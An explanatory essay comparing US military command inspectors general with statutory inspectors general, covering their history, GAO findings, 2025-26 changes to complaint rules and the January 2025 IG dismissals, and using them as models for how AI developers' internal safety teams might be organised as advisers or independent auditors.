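# Military and Statutory Inspectors General as Models for AI Safety Oversight

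## Two kinds of inspector general, and the question for AI developers

An inspector general (IG) is an official inside an organisation who inspects it, investigates complaints and reports on how well it works. The United States has two kinds. A military IG serves a commander, or the civilian head of a service, as a confidential adviser and fact-finder. A statutory IG sits inside a federal department or agency under a law that protects the office and requires it to report to both Congress and the agency's head. Schmitz (2013), a former statutory IG of the Defense Department, starts from the same division in *The Inspector General Handbook*. He describes military IGs as concerned with discipline, morale, training and readiness, and civilian statutory IGs as concerned with fraud, waste and abuse.

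Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence now have safety teams whose job resembles an inspector's. The teams test new models for dangerous behaviour and report what they find to the company's leaders. It is not settled whether they should work for those leaders or be somewhat independent of them. The two kinds of inspector general provide long experience with both arrangements.

### Washington's inspector

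The office of inspector general came from Europe. Louis XIV appointed inspectors of infantry and cavalry in 1668 to review the troops and report to him, according to the U.S. Army's *IG History*. The Continental Army of 1775 badly needed a similar office because its militias had no common drill or equipment. In October 1777 George Washington put the idea to a council of fourteen generals, who agreed that the army should have an inspector general, mainly to teach it one set of manoeuvres.

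Congress had its own reasons for wanting an inspector. It was paying for the army, and it wanted information about its investment and assurance that the soldiers would stay under civilian authority. Thomas Conway, an Irish-born brigadier trained in the French service, sent Congress a plan and offered himself for the post. Sanger's *The Inspector General's Department* gives the terms that followed in December 1777: the inspector's reports would go to the Board of War, which handled military business for Congress, and complaints would go to Congress itself. Conway got the job, but Washington protested in writing and never employed him as an inspector. Conway resigned in April 1778.

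By then Washington preferred Friedrich von Steuben, a former Prussian officer who had reached the winter camp at Valley Forge in February. Nobody there could give a reliable count of the men or their weapons, and each colonel drilled his regiment in his own way. Steuben formed a guard of 120 men, drilled it himself and used it to teach the other officers. Congress appointed him inspector general on 5 May 1778. The inspections that followed were detailed. Sanger quotes a witness who watched Steuben and his assistants spend seven hours on one small brigade, handling every musket and counting the cartridges.

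Steuben's promotion lost him goodwill, because officers of his own rank and below now saw him as a rival. In June Washington ordered that he must first approve every new rule, and that the ordinary commanders would run exercises, with the inspectors only assisting. Steuben instead proposed that the inspector answer to the Board of War and that Congress decide any dispute between the inspector and the commander-in-chief, but Washington objected again.

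Who won? The Army's history says that Washington's preference for an inspector answerable only to the chain of command prevailed. The plan that Congress adopted in February 1779, as Sanger reports it, is messier than that. It made the inspector general subject to both Congress and the commander-in-chief, and it sent reports of defects both to the officer who had ordered the inspection and to the Board of War. Washington won the working relationship, while Congress kept a copy of the reports. (Sanger thought it fortunate that the original design had failed, but he was an Army inspector general himself and hardly a neutral judge.)

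The Army still sees the inspector as the "confidential assistant of his commander", a role that Whitehorne (1998), in *The Inspectors General of the United States Army, 1903-1939*, credits Steuben with creating. In 1876 the Secretary of War strengthened this relationship by telling inspectors in the field to report directly to the general commanding their unit. Until then, a local commander could reasonably suspect his inspector of spying for a higher headquarters.

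### Why Congress built a different office

Civilian agencies had no counterpart to Steuben. Some had internal audit and investigation units, and a few acquired inspectors. The State Department got one in 1959, and the Department of Agriculture got one in 1962 after a fraud scandal involving the Texas businessman Billie Sol Estes. The larger push came in the 1970s from problems at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), which ran Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) reports that congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at HEW and weak audit units that had failed to stop it. Congress gave HEW an inspector general by statute in 1976.

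Losses to fraud and theft looked enormous, but nobody knew their size well. A member of Congress told a U.S. Senate hearing that the Justice Department put them at between $2.5 billion and $25 billion, out of more than $250 billion a year in federal payments. HEW's new inspector general had by then reported losses of over $7 billion a year in that department alone. The Justice Department's range was so wide because departments were not systematically collecting information on fraud, according to GAO's *H.R. 8588, a Bill To Establish an Office of Inspector General* (1978), testimony from the agency that audits the government for Congress.

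The Inspector General Act followed in October 1978. *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) places it among the reforms that Congress passed in response to Watergate, which helps explain why it did more than add auditors. The Senate committee behind the bill saw an "inherent conflict of interest" wherever the people who audit a programme work under the person who runs it. More diligent staff would not remove that conflict, so Congress changed whom the auditors worked for.

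The U.S. Congress' *Inspector General Act of 1978* (1978; Public Law 95-452) created twelve inspectors general at first. The President appoints each of them with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. Each IG remains inside the agency, reporting to its head and working under that person's "general supervision". Unusually, the IG must also keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about fraud and other serious problems, and about progress in correcting them. Seventy federal bodies now have a statutory IG, most of them under this Act.

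### The Pentagon gets both

Congress left the Department of Defense out of the 1978 law, although GAO's testimony that summer had discussed including it. The same testimony described the difficulty that GAO, Congress's auditor, had in getting military IGs' reports. The reports were confidential, which made them useful to commanders but also kept them from GAO.

The gap lasted four years. In April 1981 the Secretary of Defense set up a department-wide review office on his own authority, and in February 1982 GAO's *Who Is Watching the Defense Dollars?* weighed the merits of a statutory IG modelled on those in the civil agencies. The services objected. Richard Trefry, then the Army's inspector general, later illustrated their resistance in his foreword to Schmitz's handbook. He wrote that under the 1978 Act, "instead of becoming teachers, the inspectors became cops," whereas he thought an inspector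 general should be first the commander's confidant and second the best teacher in the organisation.

Congress went ahead with the law, which an official list of office-holders, *Department of Defense Inspectors General*, dates to 8 September 1982. Joseph Sherick, who had been running the Secretary's review office, took the oath as the first statutory IG on 20 May 1983. President Reagan said in a statement that day that he had never meant to exempt the Pentagon from his campaign against waste (Reagan Library, 1983).

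The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps kept their own inspectors. The Defense Department, which the present administration calls the Department of War, therefore has both kinds of IG. Its statutory inspector, the DoD IG, can give the service inspectors policy direction and ask for their help, but they still work for the leaders of their own services. Laws establish the service inspectors too, but the Congressional Research Service leaves them out of its count of statutory IGs because it considers their structure and authority too different.

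### Adviser and auditor

Three questions separate the two designs. Who decides what the watchdog looks at? Who receives the findings? Who can remove the watchdog?

In the adviser model, the inspector general examines what the leader asks about, reports to the leader in confidence, can be dismissed by the leader at will, and depends on the leader to act. In the auditor model, the inspector general chooses what to examine within a remit set by someone other than the leader, sends findings to a second audience as well as the leader, and is accountable for the job to someone other than the leader.

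Real offices only approximate these types. The DoD IG comes close to the auditor on the first question, since its mission, according to DoD OIG's *About DoD Office of Inspector General*, includes initiating audits and investigations as well as conducting them. But Congress orders some reviews by law, so even a statutory IG does not choose all of its own work. Practice departs furthest from the types on the third question. The agency head appoints the IG in thirty of the smaller federal bodies. In the large departments, the President appoints the IG and is also the superior of the secretary whose department the IG audits. Since 1986, the Army's top inspector has been responsible to the civilian Secretary of the Army and only "responsive" to the general who serves as chief of staff.

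Two other roles are easy to confuse with an inspector's, and the power to give orders marks them off.

| Role | Who sets the agenda | Who receives the findings | Who can remove the person | Can this person order a change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser | The leader | The leader | The leader | No |
| Auditor | The auditor, within a fixed remit | The leader and a second body | Someone other than the leader | No |
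| Outside regulator | The regulator, under its statute | The regulator's own agency | The government | Yes, by law |
| Ordinary manager | The manager's superior | The manager's superior | The manager's superior | Yes, within the manager's area |

A regulator belongs to a different organisation from the one it oversees and can compel or punish it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at the plants it oversees, but they remain regulators however long they stay. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* discusses this example and argues that physical presence is only one possible feature of close supervision. Continuous access and knowledge of the particular firm matter more.

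A manager, by contrast, runs programmes and so has a stake in their looking healthy. For that reason, the House committee that drew up the HEW position asked for an official with "no program operating responsibilities". The Army had a related problem with inspectors taking on other duties. Alexander Hamilton, as inspector general in 1798, worked more or less as a deputy commander, and for a century afterwards senior inspectors took executive posts whenever war broke out. According to Whitehorne, unit inspectors found many failures of supply, health and transport during the war with Spain in 1898, but little came of their findings because most of the senior inspectors were away on line duty.

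### What a safety team does

A safety team at an AI developer measures how well a new model can do things that might cause serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It then advises the company's leaders on training and release. Much of this work refers to a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which risks it measures and what it must do when a model reaches a set threshold.

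*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how this worked at OpenAI in October 2024. A Preparedness Team tracked dangerous capabilities as models grew stronger. It reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to refer a case to the company's leadership and board, and could recommend ways to reduce the risk. Leadership then chose what to do, and the board could veto the choice. The chief executive appointed the advisory group after consulting the board, and the framework gave its members no protection against removal. On the three questions, the advisory group was mostly an adviser. It also had a second audience in the board, but this was a weak check because the board depended on the group for its information.

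In this comparison, a safety framework resembles the statute, but the company writes it. Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years and now runs an institute that campaigns for outside audits. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he says of the developers, "They kind of write their own rules." He has a cause to promote, but his point is hard to dispute where no law sets the framework's contents.

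Should an AI developer's safety team be a trusted adviser to leadership or an independent auditor? An adviser may learn more and get more done, since leaders open up to people they trust. But leaders can also ignore an adviser in private, and this is most serious when the findings concern the leaders themselves.

### An analogy between a state and a company

Nobody seems to have framed this question in terms of inspectors general. Writers on AI governance have instead borrowed from related institutions. Caputo's model is the independent agency, such as the Federal Reserve, with its long terms and protection from dismissal. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* draws on the panel that reviews Meta's content decisions. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) use corporate auditing in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, and note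 that assurance inside AI companies has had far less attention than outside evaluations and safety frameworks. Comparing safety teams with IGs therefore means combining two separate literatures, one on government watchdogs and one on AI companies.

The analogy is imperfect, mainly because a company has no Congress. Its nearest equivalent is the board of directors, which can be replaced after a dispute with management. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but within days he was reinstated and the board was being replaced. A cabinet secretary, by contrast, cannot replace Congress after a bad report. A statutory IG's duties are also set by a law that the agency cannot amend, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy.

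Government and AI companies also differ in purpose. Caputo argues that a president and an independent agency are both supposed to serve the public, so insulating one from the other is a question of how best to do that. In an AI company, the safety team's aims can conflict with the profit motive, which he takes as a reason for more insulation than government needs. That seems right, but timing is a reason for less. Much of a statutory IG's work concerns money an agency has already spent, so a report that arrives some months late keeps most of its value. A safety team's finding is most useful before the model ships, when the people who can act on it are the company's own leaders.

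## How a military inspector general works for the commander

Today's Army keeps most of what Washington asked for. A general who commands troops has an inspector general on their personal staff. This officer, the command IG, works for the general. Congress outlined the system in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. Army Regulation 20-1, *Inspector General Activities and Procedures* (2020), gives the details.

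### On the general's personal staff

Under section 7020 of Title 10, the Army's senior inspector general inquires into the Army's discipline, efficiency, economy, morale, training and readiness, and reports to the Secretary of the Army and the chief of staff. The inspector general may propose inspections and recommend investigations, but the Secretary and the chief of staff direct the inspections of Army-wide problems. A command inspector general covers the same subjects at a lower level, "as directed by the commander".

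The Army calls the person who gives this direction, normally the commander, the directing authority. An IG may not inspect or investigate without the directing authority's written permission. Laws and regulations require a few inspections anyway, such as regular checks on the housing of recovering service members.

The job has four parts. In an inspection, the IG looks for the root cause of a problem that recurs across the command and recommends a remedy. Assistance means helping a soldier, a soldier's relative or a civilian employee with a problem such as a pay error. In an investigation, the IG tests an allegation that a particular person did something wrong. Teaching and training, which was also part of Steuben's work, means explaining Army policy to units and passing on what has worked elsewhere.

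IGs are supposed to extend the "eyes, ears, voice, and conscience" of their commanders. The Army wants the command IG to be a confidant with whom the commander can discuss anything, and it expects IGs to learn the commander's goals, methods and even personality. Much of their advice is informal. They move around the command, notice things and tell the commander in person, because a written report would often arrive too late to be useful. (They must still log the conversation in the IG database.)

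The commander also has strong influence over the IG's career, writing both levels of the command IG's performance rating and signing the credentials that set out the IG's authority. Uniformed IGs serve for only about 24 to 36 months, according to GAO's *Military Inspectors General* (2022), and then return to careers in which those ratings matter. Civilian staff stay for 5 to 20 years on average, depending on the service.

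The Army somewhat limits commanders' control over their IGs. Its senior inspector approves or rejects the officers whom commands nominate as IGs, and a commander needs the senior inspector's agreement to end an IG's tour early. But a commander who relieves an IG for cause does not need that agreement and only has to report the relief immediately.

Even so, the U.S. Army describes its IGs as independent and tells commanders to give them "a high degree of independence" and unlimited access to information. It also keeps the IG's section under the commander's sole control, so that nobody else can influence its people, budget or operations. In practice, the IG is independent of everyone except the commander. The Army also expects soldiers to keep bringing complaints to the IG when they think the commander is part of the problem. That is a lot to ask of them, because the commander writes the IG's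 rating.

IGs cannot order changes outside their own system. Command IGs review draft policies but do not approve them. They return the drafts marked "reviewed with comments" and avoid the word "concur", because they may later have to inspect a unit against the same policy and would then seem to be defending their own work.

### Who learns what

Few soldiers would talk to an IG if they expected others to learn their names, so the Army takes steps to protect their identities. It wants the IG's office away from headquarters, ideally in a busy place where a visitor will not stand out. IGs may not share open office space with other staff. They must protect a complainant's identity as far as possible, but they may never promise confidentiality, because they sometimes have to reveal a name to handle a case.

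The most sensitive information stays among the complainant, the IG and the commander, a group the Army calls a triangle. The command's lawyers may also be included. A complainant normally learns only what directly affects him or her. The commander can learn almost everything, though an IG need not name a source whose identity has no bearing on the problem.

Inspections carry more protection because their purpose is to find the causes of problems rather than assign blame. The report on a recurring problem leaves out which person or unit supplied which fact, so the commander can circulate it widely. If a team reveals a source, perhaps to credit a unit for good practice, it must warn that unit's commander not to use the information to reward, punish or evaluate anyone. The Army also restricts the use of IG records as grounds for action against individuals. Without these limits, a unit could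 easily regret admitting a fault to an inspector.

When the complaint is about the commander, however, the IG must keep the confidential details from that commander and take them to a higher commander or a higher IG. Allegations against generals, colonels awaiting promotion to general and senior civilians go to the Army's senior inspector, within two working days where practicable. Command IGs normally serve generals, so even the Army, which is strongly committed to the adviser model, sends almost every accusation against an IG's own commander to someone other than that IG.

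However, the rule covers only misconduct, not bad judgement. If an inspection finds that the general's own policy is failing, the findings go to the general, because nobody has alleged misconduct. If the command cannot fix a problem, the IG can pass it to the next headquarters through IG channels, unless the commander prefers to handle it through the chain of command.

### One complaint, from intake to report

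Suppose a sergeant complains that a lieutenant colonel in her division gives the best assignments to his friends. GAO found that all four services follow the same basic process for a complaint like this.

1. The sergeant contacts the division's IG in person, by phone or online. The staff enter the complaint in their case system and check that it belongs to them. In the Army, the right IG is usually the one who serves the commander of the accused person.
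2. The staff interview her and collect her documents. They then choose a course of action: help her directly, dismiss the complaint, refer it to another authority, transfer it to another IG or look into it themselves.
3. If they look into it, they begin with a preliminary inquiry, which should generally end within 30 days of the complaint. They gather evidence, consult experts and a lawyer, and work out whether the case needs a full investigation and who should carry it out.
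4. If the case does need one, either the command or the IG can investigate. Officials at an Army command told GAO that Army rules have them refer most allegations to the command. For the IG to take the case, the directing authority must sign a written directive.
5. An IG investigation generally ends within 90 to 180 days of the complaint. A lawyer reviews the findings, and the lieutenant colonel can respond if the evidence goes against him. The report and its recommendations then go to the directing authority.

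The general therefore decides whether the IG may investigate and, later, what to do about the report. In the Air Force, the equivalent official also approves the report.

Army regulation allows IGs to assist people and to conduct an "investigative inquiry", a less formal kind of fact-finding, without the commander's written permission. But GAO noted that a command IG needs written authority to direct and approve such an inquiry, so IGs may have little freedom to act alone.

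If the IG refers the sergeant's complaint to the command, the commander assigns someone to investigate it. The U.S. Army requires the IG to give that person the relevant documents the sergeant supplied, except the complaint form. The Army acknowledges that this may make anonymity impossible.

Some complaints follow other routes, and for these the general does not get to choose who investigates.

| Complaint | Who handles it |
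| --- | --- |
| A general or senior civilian did something wrong | Specialists under the service's senior IG, unless the DoD IG takes the case |
| Someone retaliated against a service member for reporting wrongdoing | The DoD IG, or a military IG outside the immediate chain of command |
| A serious crime, such as sexual assault | Criminal investigators |
| An Army IG did something wrong | The next higher IG |

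### What GAO found at 21 offices

Two House subcommittee chairs asked GAO how well this system handles complaints. Between June 2021 and September 2022, GAO staff visited 21 offices, some virtually. These were the headquarters IGs of the four services, 16 of the more than 390 command IGs, and the IG of Indo-Pacific Command, which directs American forces in that region. The staff interviewed officials and compared each office's rules with the professional standards for federal IGs. GAO chose the offices to get a mix of sizes, staffing and locations, so its findings do not show how common a problem is among the offices it did not visit.

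GAO found that the offices had adequate procedures for taking in complaints, investigating them and reviewing the results. Its main criticism was that some command IGs were required or expected to get the directing authority's approval before opening an investigation. The Army, the Air Force and Indo-Pacific Command required this approval. The Marine Corps had no written rule, but its officials expected IGs to ask permission. GAO did not fault the Navy on this point. The services' headquarters IGs can open investigations without approval, although they lack the civilian IGs' authority over their own staffing and budgets.

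Several of the services' headquarters IGs responded that nobody had told them of a commander preventing an investigation. They also said that a command IG whose commander refused could take the complaint to the service's headquarters IG. GAO replied that the written policies did not explicitly mention this option, and that having to ask the commander's permission affects an IG's independence even if no commander has ever refused.

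I would not expect many recorded refusals under such rules.

Staff at one Army command told GAO that they expected the commander to assign other people to investigate complaints, except those involving reprisal or senior officials. An IG who expects this has no reason to ask for the case.

All four services told GAO that more than 90 percent of complaints end without an IG investigation. Many complaints belong with another office and others need only a piece of information, so the figure does not show that IGs bury complaints. The services also reported the figure themselves, and their counts are hard to compare. The Air Force and Navy reported tens of thousands of complaints a year, while the Army and Marine Corps reported around 2,000.

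As a result, some command IGs get almost no practice at investigating. One Air Force office had not conducted an investigation since 2014, and its staff said they would have to consult the manual if they got one. Two other Air Force offices had gone three years without a formal investigation. GAO worried that these staff would lose their skills, especially as the Army, Navy and Air Force did not reliably require or track refresher training. This lack of practice matters less for an adviser than for an auditor, because an adviser also inspects, trains and counsels. But a serious allegation may go to someone who has never conducted an investigation.

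GAO made seven recommendations, four of them about what should happen after a commander refuses. GAO has since recorded the results, which vary:

- In January 2024 the Air Force told its IGs to transfer the case to the next higher IG whenever a commander declines a recommendation to investigate.
- In June 2024 Indo-Pacific Command told its IG to inform the complainant about the DoD IG's hotline. GAO had wanted the IG to refer the case, so this is weaker, because the complainant has to start again.
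- In January 2025 the Marine Corps told command IGs to send matters affecting their independence or impartiality to its headquarters IG.
- The Army agreed to make the change, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with no update as of May 2025.

GAO counts the first three as implemented. The Air Force's version looks best. The commander can still refuse, but a second IG outside the command now sees each refusal and can act on it.

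### Tighter rules on complaints since 2025

GAO worried that commanders could stop an investigation too easily, while Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, thinks that complainants can start one too easily. In an April 2025 video reported by the military news site Task & Purpose, he said that complaints nobody could verify were ending careers too often, and that he wanted to reform the process "so commanders can be commanders".

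The Army soon amended its regulation. *Army Directive 2025-07 (Standardization of Investigation and Personnel Action Processes)* (2025) requires an IG to determine, before referring a complaint, that some actionable or credible evidence supports it and that it warrants further investigation.

Hegseth followed with a memo to the secretaries of the military departments on 30 September 2025, entitled "IG Oversight and Reform: Enhancing Timeliness, Transparency, and Due Process in Administrative Investigations". It required a "credibility assessment" of every complaint within seven duty days. Military Times' *What troops need to know about Hegseth's new memos for the force* (2025) explained that the office must then close the complaint or take it further. Officials who spoke to Reuters for *'Assault on oversight'* (2025) knew of no earlier timeline for evaluating complaints, but GAO had recorded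 a general limit of 30 days for the preliminary inquiry, which serves a similar purpose.

The credibility test matters as much as the deadline. Nieberg (2025), in *Hegseth wants AI used in inspector general investigations*, quotes Hegseth's definition of credible evidence as "attributable or corroborated information", judged by its source, nature and circumstances. An anonymous complaint is not attributable, so it needs corroboration, which the IG now has little time to find. Former military lawyers told the outlet that the definition could hamper investigations that begin with anonymous reports.

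The memo also requires investigators to update the accused every 14 days, including on their next steps. They may not pursue a complaint made more than a year after the event unless there is "new compelling evidence". Promotions and assignments generally continue during an investigation. IG offices must track repeat complainants, and the memo refers to prosecution for false statements.

Hegseth's stated reason was that people had "weaponized" the IG process, to the benefit of "complainers, ideologues and poor performers". Reuters found current and former officials who agreed that people in the military can use complaints to settle scores. An open investigation can also hold up an officer's career even if it finds no wrongdoing.

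Critics think the changes will silence honest complainants too. Andrew Bakaj, who used to work in the DoD IG's office, said in Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) that Hegseth's speech announcing the changes had "chilled the ability for anybody to come forward". In a letter that November, which the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee also signed, the House Oversight Democrats (2025) objected that the memo did not define "frivolous" complaints and seemed to treat repeat complaints as frivolous. They also asked how far it applied to the services' own IGs.

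Their objection to the 14-day updates is persuasive, because an officer who knows the investigators' next step has time to pressure a witness or destroy evidence. Their objection to the seven-day deadline is only partly persuasive. They point out that the DoD IG has 60 days to review a reprisal complaint, which suggests that a week is too short for a difficult case. But they also say the deadline conflicts with the duty to tell the DoD IG about allegations against senior officials within five working days, and an office could send that notice before it finished its assessment.

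On 6 October 2026 Hegseth announced further limits in a video statement, according to *Hegseth orders Pentagon overhaul of inspector-general complaint rules* (2026) from J News Network, a small Ohio news site. IGs will consider an anonymous complaint only if it alleges fraud, waste or abuse, or includes specific and credible evidence of lawbreaking, other serious wrongdoing or a grave threat to public health or safety. He again said that commanders needed relief from frivolous complaints and that the new process would protect people who report real misconduct.

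Congress has put some protections into law, including the ban on reprisals against service members who go to an IG. But much of the complaint process is set by regulations and memos, and the leaders military IGs serve can rewrite those. The sergeant who suspects favouritism would probably now have to give her name, and if the IG referred her case, the commander's investigator would receive her documents.

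## How a statutory inspector general is kept independent, and how the protections fared

A statutory IG's protections are in an Act of Congress, so a Secretary of Defense cannot change them with a memo. Congress wrote the first of them in 1978 and added more in 1988, 2008, 2016 and 2022. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen IGs without the advance notice that the Act requires. A judge later found that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the IGs.

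### What each protection prevents

An agency head who chooses the agency's inspector general can choose a lenient one. Senate confirmation guards against this, but only half of the statutory IGs go through it. The Congressional Research Service quotes a GAO lawyer who thought that an IG is more independent the further the appointing official is from the body being audited. Others worry that Senate confirmation makes the job more political. Confirmation is also slow, which leaves posts vacant.

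Almost no IG has a fixed term, and the President can dismiss the ones he appoints for any reason. But he must give Congress 30 days' written notice with the "substantive rationale" for the removal. This is meant to prevent quiet dismissals by giving members of Congress a month to ask whether the IG was about to report something embarrassing, though they cannot veto the decision.

IGs also hire their own staff. If agency heads did the hiring, they could leave investigators' posts empty or fill them with friends. Since 2008, IGs have also had access to independent legal counsel, so they need not rely on the agency's lawyers.

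A separate budget line makes it harder to weaken the office by underfunding it. The IG sends the agency head a budget estimate each year, and both the agency head and the President can ask Congress for less. However, the President's budget must show the IG's original figure and any comment from the IG that the lower sum would "substantially inhibit" the work. The IGs of the large departments have had their own appropriations accounts since 1988, so an agency head cannot easily spend that money on something else. IGs at smaller bodies share the agency's account and have less protection.

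IGs have direct access to their agency's records so that they don't have to rely on the goodwill of the people they investigate. They can also put witnesses under oath. Their subpoena power matters most with outsiders such as contractors, who might otherwise refuse to hand over documents.

The agency head may not stop an IG from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation. Most command IGs lack this protection. Under the Act's national security exception, the Secretary of Defense can halt DoD IG work that touches on matters such as operational plans or intelligence, but Congress must then be told. Much of the Pentagon's work could fit that description, so the main restraint on the Secretary is having to explain the decision to Congress.

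Reporting duties stop an agency from hiding what the IG finds. Twice a year the IG gives the agency head a summary of the office's work, including recommendations that the agency has not carried out. The agency head has 30 days to send it to Congress and may add comments but not alter it. The IG must report "particularly serious or flagrant" problems to the agency head immediately, and the agency head must send the report to Congress within seven days. IGs must also post most audits and evaluations online within three days of finishing them.

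Finally, Congress kept IGs out of running agency programmes, because people do not audit their own decisions well. That separation has weakened a little. After heavy fraud in pandemic relief, the Biden and second Trump administrations both brought IGs into the design of anti-fraud programmes. The Congressional Research Service points out that IGs may later have to evaluate procedures they helped write.

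### Three civilian offices beside the military ones

In its 2022 report on military IGs, GAO compared the services' IG offices with those of three civilian departments: Health and Human Services (HHS), State, and Veterans Affairs. It chose these departments because they resemble the Defense Department in complexity and geographical reach.

| | HHS IG | State IG | Veterans Affairs IG | Military service IGs |
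| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent authority over staffing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent authority over budget | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can begin an investigation without agency approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial |

The "partial" reflects the difference between the services' headquarters IGs and their command IGs. GAO found no notable difference in how the civilian and military offices take in complaints, decide what to do with them or check the quality of their work. But it found that the civilian offices report to Congress and publish some of their work, while the services do not report the findings of their IG investigations externally.

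GAO also mentioned that civilian IGs have safeguards against removal. Less than two and a half years later, President Trump dismissed the IGs of all three departments on the same day.

### The dismissals of January 2025

The IGs learned of their removal on 24 January 2025, in the first week of Trump's second term. The White House personnel office sent them a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that followed. Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 removals, while Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) counts 17. Trump told reporters he did not know the people involved, but that some were thought to be unfair or not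 doing their jobs. He called the move "a very standard thing to do."

Eight of them sued in February. Robert Storch, the DoD IG, was the first named plaintiff, and the three from GAO's comparison were also plaintiffs. They asked the court to declare that they still held their offices, to stop the government from obstructing them, and to award back pay.

On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that "President Trump violated the IGA" and called the violation "obvious" (The Washington Times, 2025). He had given Congress neither notice nor reasons. According to Law & Crime, Reyes explained that Congress amended the law in 2022 to require "detailed and case-specific reasons" because Trump had dismissed IGs in his first term and offered little beyond a "loss of confidence".

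The judge still refused to reinstate the IGs. To win reinstatement, they had to show an injury that no later remedy could repair. If she had put them back, the President could have notified Congress and lawfully removed them 30 days later. Losing those 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm", she wrote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). At a hearing in March, she had also raised the problem that he could put them on leave during those 30 days.

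Judge Reyes found that the President had broken the Act, but she did not decide whether the Constitution allows Congress to impose the notice rule on him. She paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute about the President's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. In July 2026, after that decision, she told both sides to start preparing for summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial. The court could still award the IGs back pay or declare their dismissals unlawful.

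Her reasoning shows a weakness in the notice rule. The rule gives Congress 30 days to react but gives the IG no right to stay after that, so a court that enforces it can restore very little. Congress could have used those 30 days, but the President did not give it the required notice.

### Money and staff

In September 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, the body through which IGs coordinate their work. The council trains investigators, arranges for IG offices to review one another and looks into allegations against IGs. Its money comes mostly from its members' budgets. According to the Congressional Research Service, withholding the funds effectively shut the council down for over a month, until the budget office released money in November.

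The effects reached beyond the council's staff because the council also hosts websites for a number of IG offices, as well as oversight.gov, the public library of IG reports. While these sites were down, many reports were hard to find and some online forms for reporting fraud were unavailable. When Congress wrote the reporting rules, it anticipated that an agency head might try to suppress a report, but not that the White House would cut off the website.

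IG offices have lost people too. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, a critical essay in a newsletter on presidential power, argues that the administration restricted IG offices' hiring and funding and used the threat of further cuts as leverage. The Congressional Research Service says, more cautiously, that budget and staff cuts across the executive branch appear to have affected at least some IG offices. It cites an early analysis that found some IGs issued far fewer reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026. Vacancies at the top may have contributed.

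Scarce resources also affect which cases an office takes. Executive Functions reports that the Justice Department's IG office declined to investigate allegedly political firings at the FBI, partly because of "limited resources". An outsider cannot easily tell whether that was the real reason, since an office that wanted to avoid a fight with the administration could say the same thing.

### Two inspectors general at the Pentagon

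After Storch's removal, Steven Stebbins, a career official, ran the DoD IG's office on an acting basis. In April 2025 his office opened an inquiry into whether Hegseth had improperly shared sensitive information on Signal, a commercial messaging app (Shane, 2025, *Watchdog to investigate Hegseth’s sharing of airstrike info on Signal*). The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the inquiry.

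Stebbins completed the inquiry, and Executive Functions describes his report as very critical of Hegseth. The essay calls it surprising that Hegseth let the inquiry run, because he had announced his overhaul of the IG process months earlier. It gives two reasons. The episode was embarrassing and hard to defend, and the request from both parties gave Stebbins support that an acting official would not otherwise have had.

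The Senate later confirmed Platte Moring, a political appointee in Trump's first administration, as the permanent IG. His staff proposed to evaluate how the military chose targets in its attacks on small boats that it accused of smuggling drugs. The attacks began in September 2025 and had killed at least 193 people by the following May, according to the Associated Press's *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military’s boat strikes in Latin America* (2026). Some Democratic lawmakers and military legal scholars have questioned whether the attacks are legal, while the administration says the country is at war with the drug cartels.

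Executive Functions cites a New York Times report that Moring froze the proposal. He wanted "to consult department leadership" first and worried that the review "could become highly political". The Act did not require him to consult anyone. If the report is right, a statutory IG with full legal protection chose to act like a command IG and consult his superiors before opening a sensitive inquiry.

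This kind of restraint is also harder for Congress to see. If Hegseth had used his national security power to block the evaluation, Congress would have been entitled to notice. No notice is required when an IG holds back his own staff, and this case became public only through the press.

On 11 May 2026 the DoD IG's office announced an evaluation of whether the strikes had followed the Joint Targeting Cycle, the military's six-phase procedure that runs from the commander's objectives to an assessment after the attack. The office called the project "self-initiated". It also told Bloomberg that the project was not a response to a query from Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon’s internal watchdog to probe US attacks on boats in the Caribbean*. The evaluation will not consider whether the strikes are legal, and the office has given no date for finishing it.

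It is unclear from the public record whether Moring narrowed the review or only delayed it. The staff's original idea also concerned targeting, so the new evaluation may be close to what they first proposed. Executive Functions, writing before the announcement, cited the freeze as evidence that an IG will hold back without pressure from Congress. That argument is weaker now because the office began the evaluation without a request from Congress.

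The two cases also differ in ways unrelated to Congress. The Signal inquiry concerned one official's use of a phone app. The boat strikes are a continuing military campaign that the President supports, and a review of targeting involves classified intelligence. Even a very independent IG might move more slowly on the strikes. Still, the cases give some reason to doubt that Senate confirmation makes an IG bolder, because the acting official completed an inquiry into the Secretary himself despite having less formal standing than his successor.

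### Trouble for two cabinet secretaries

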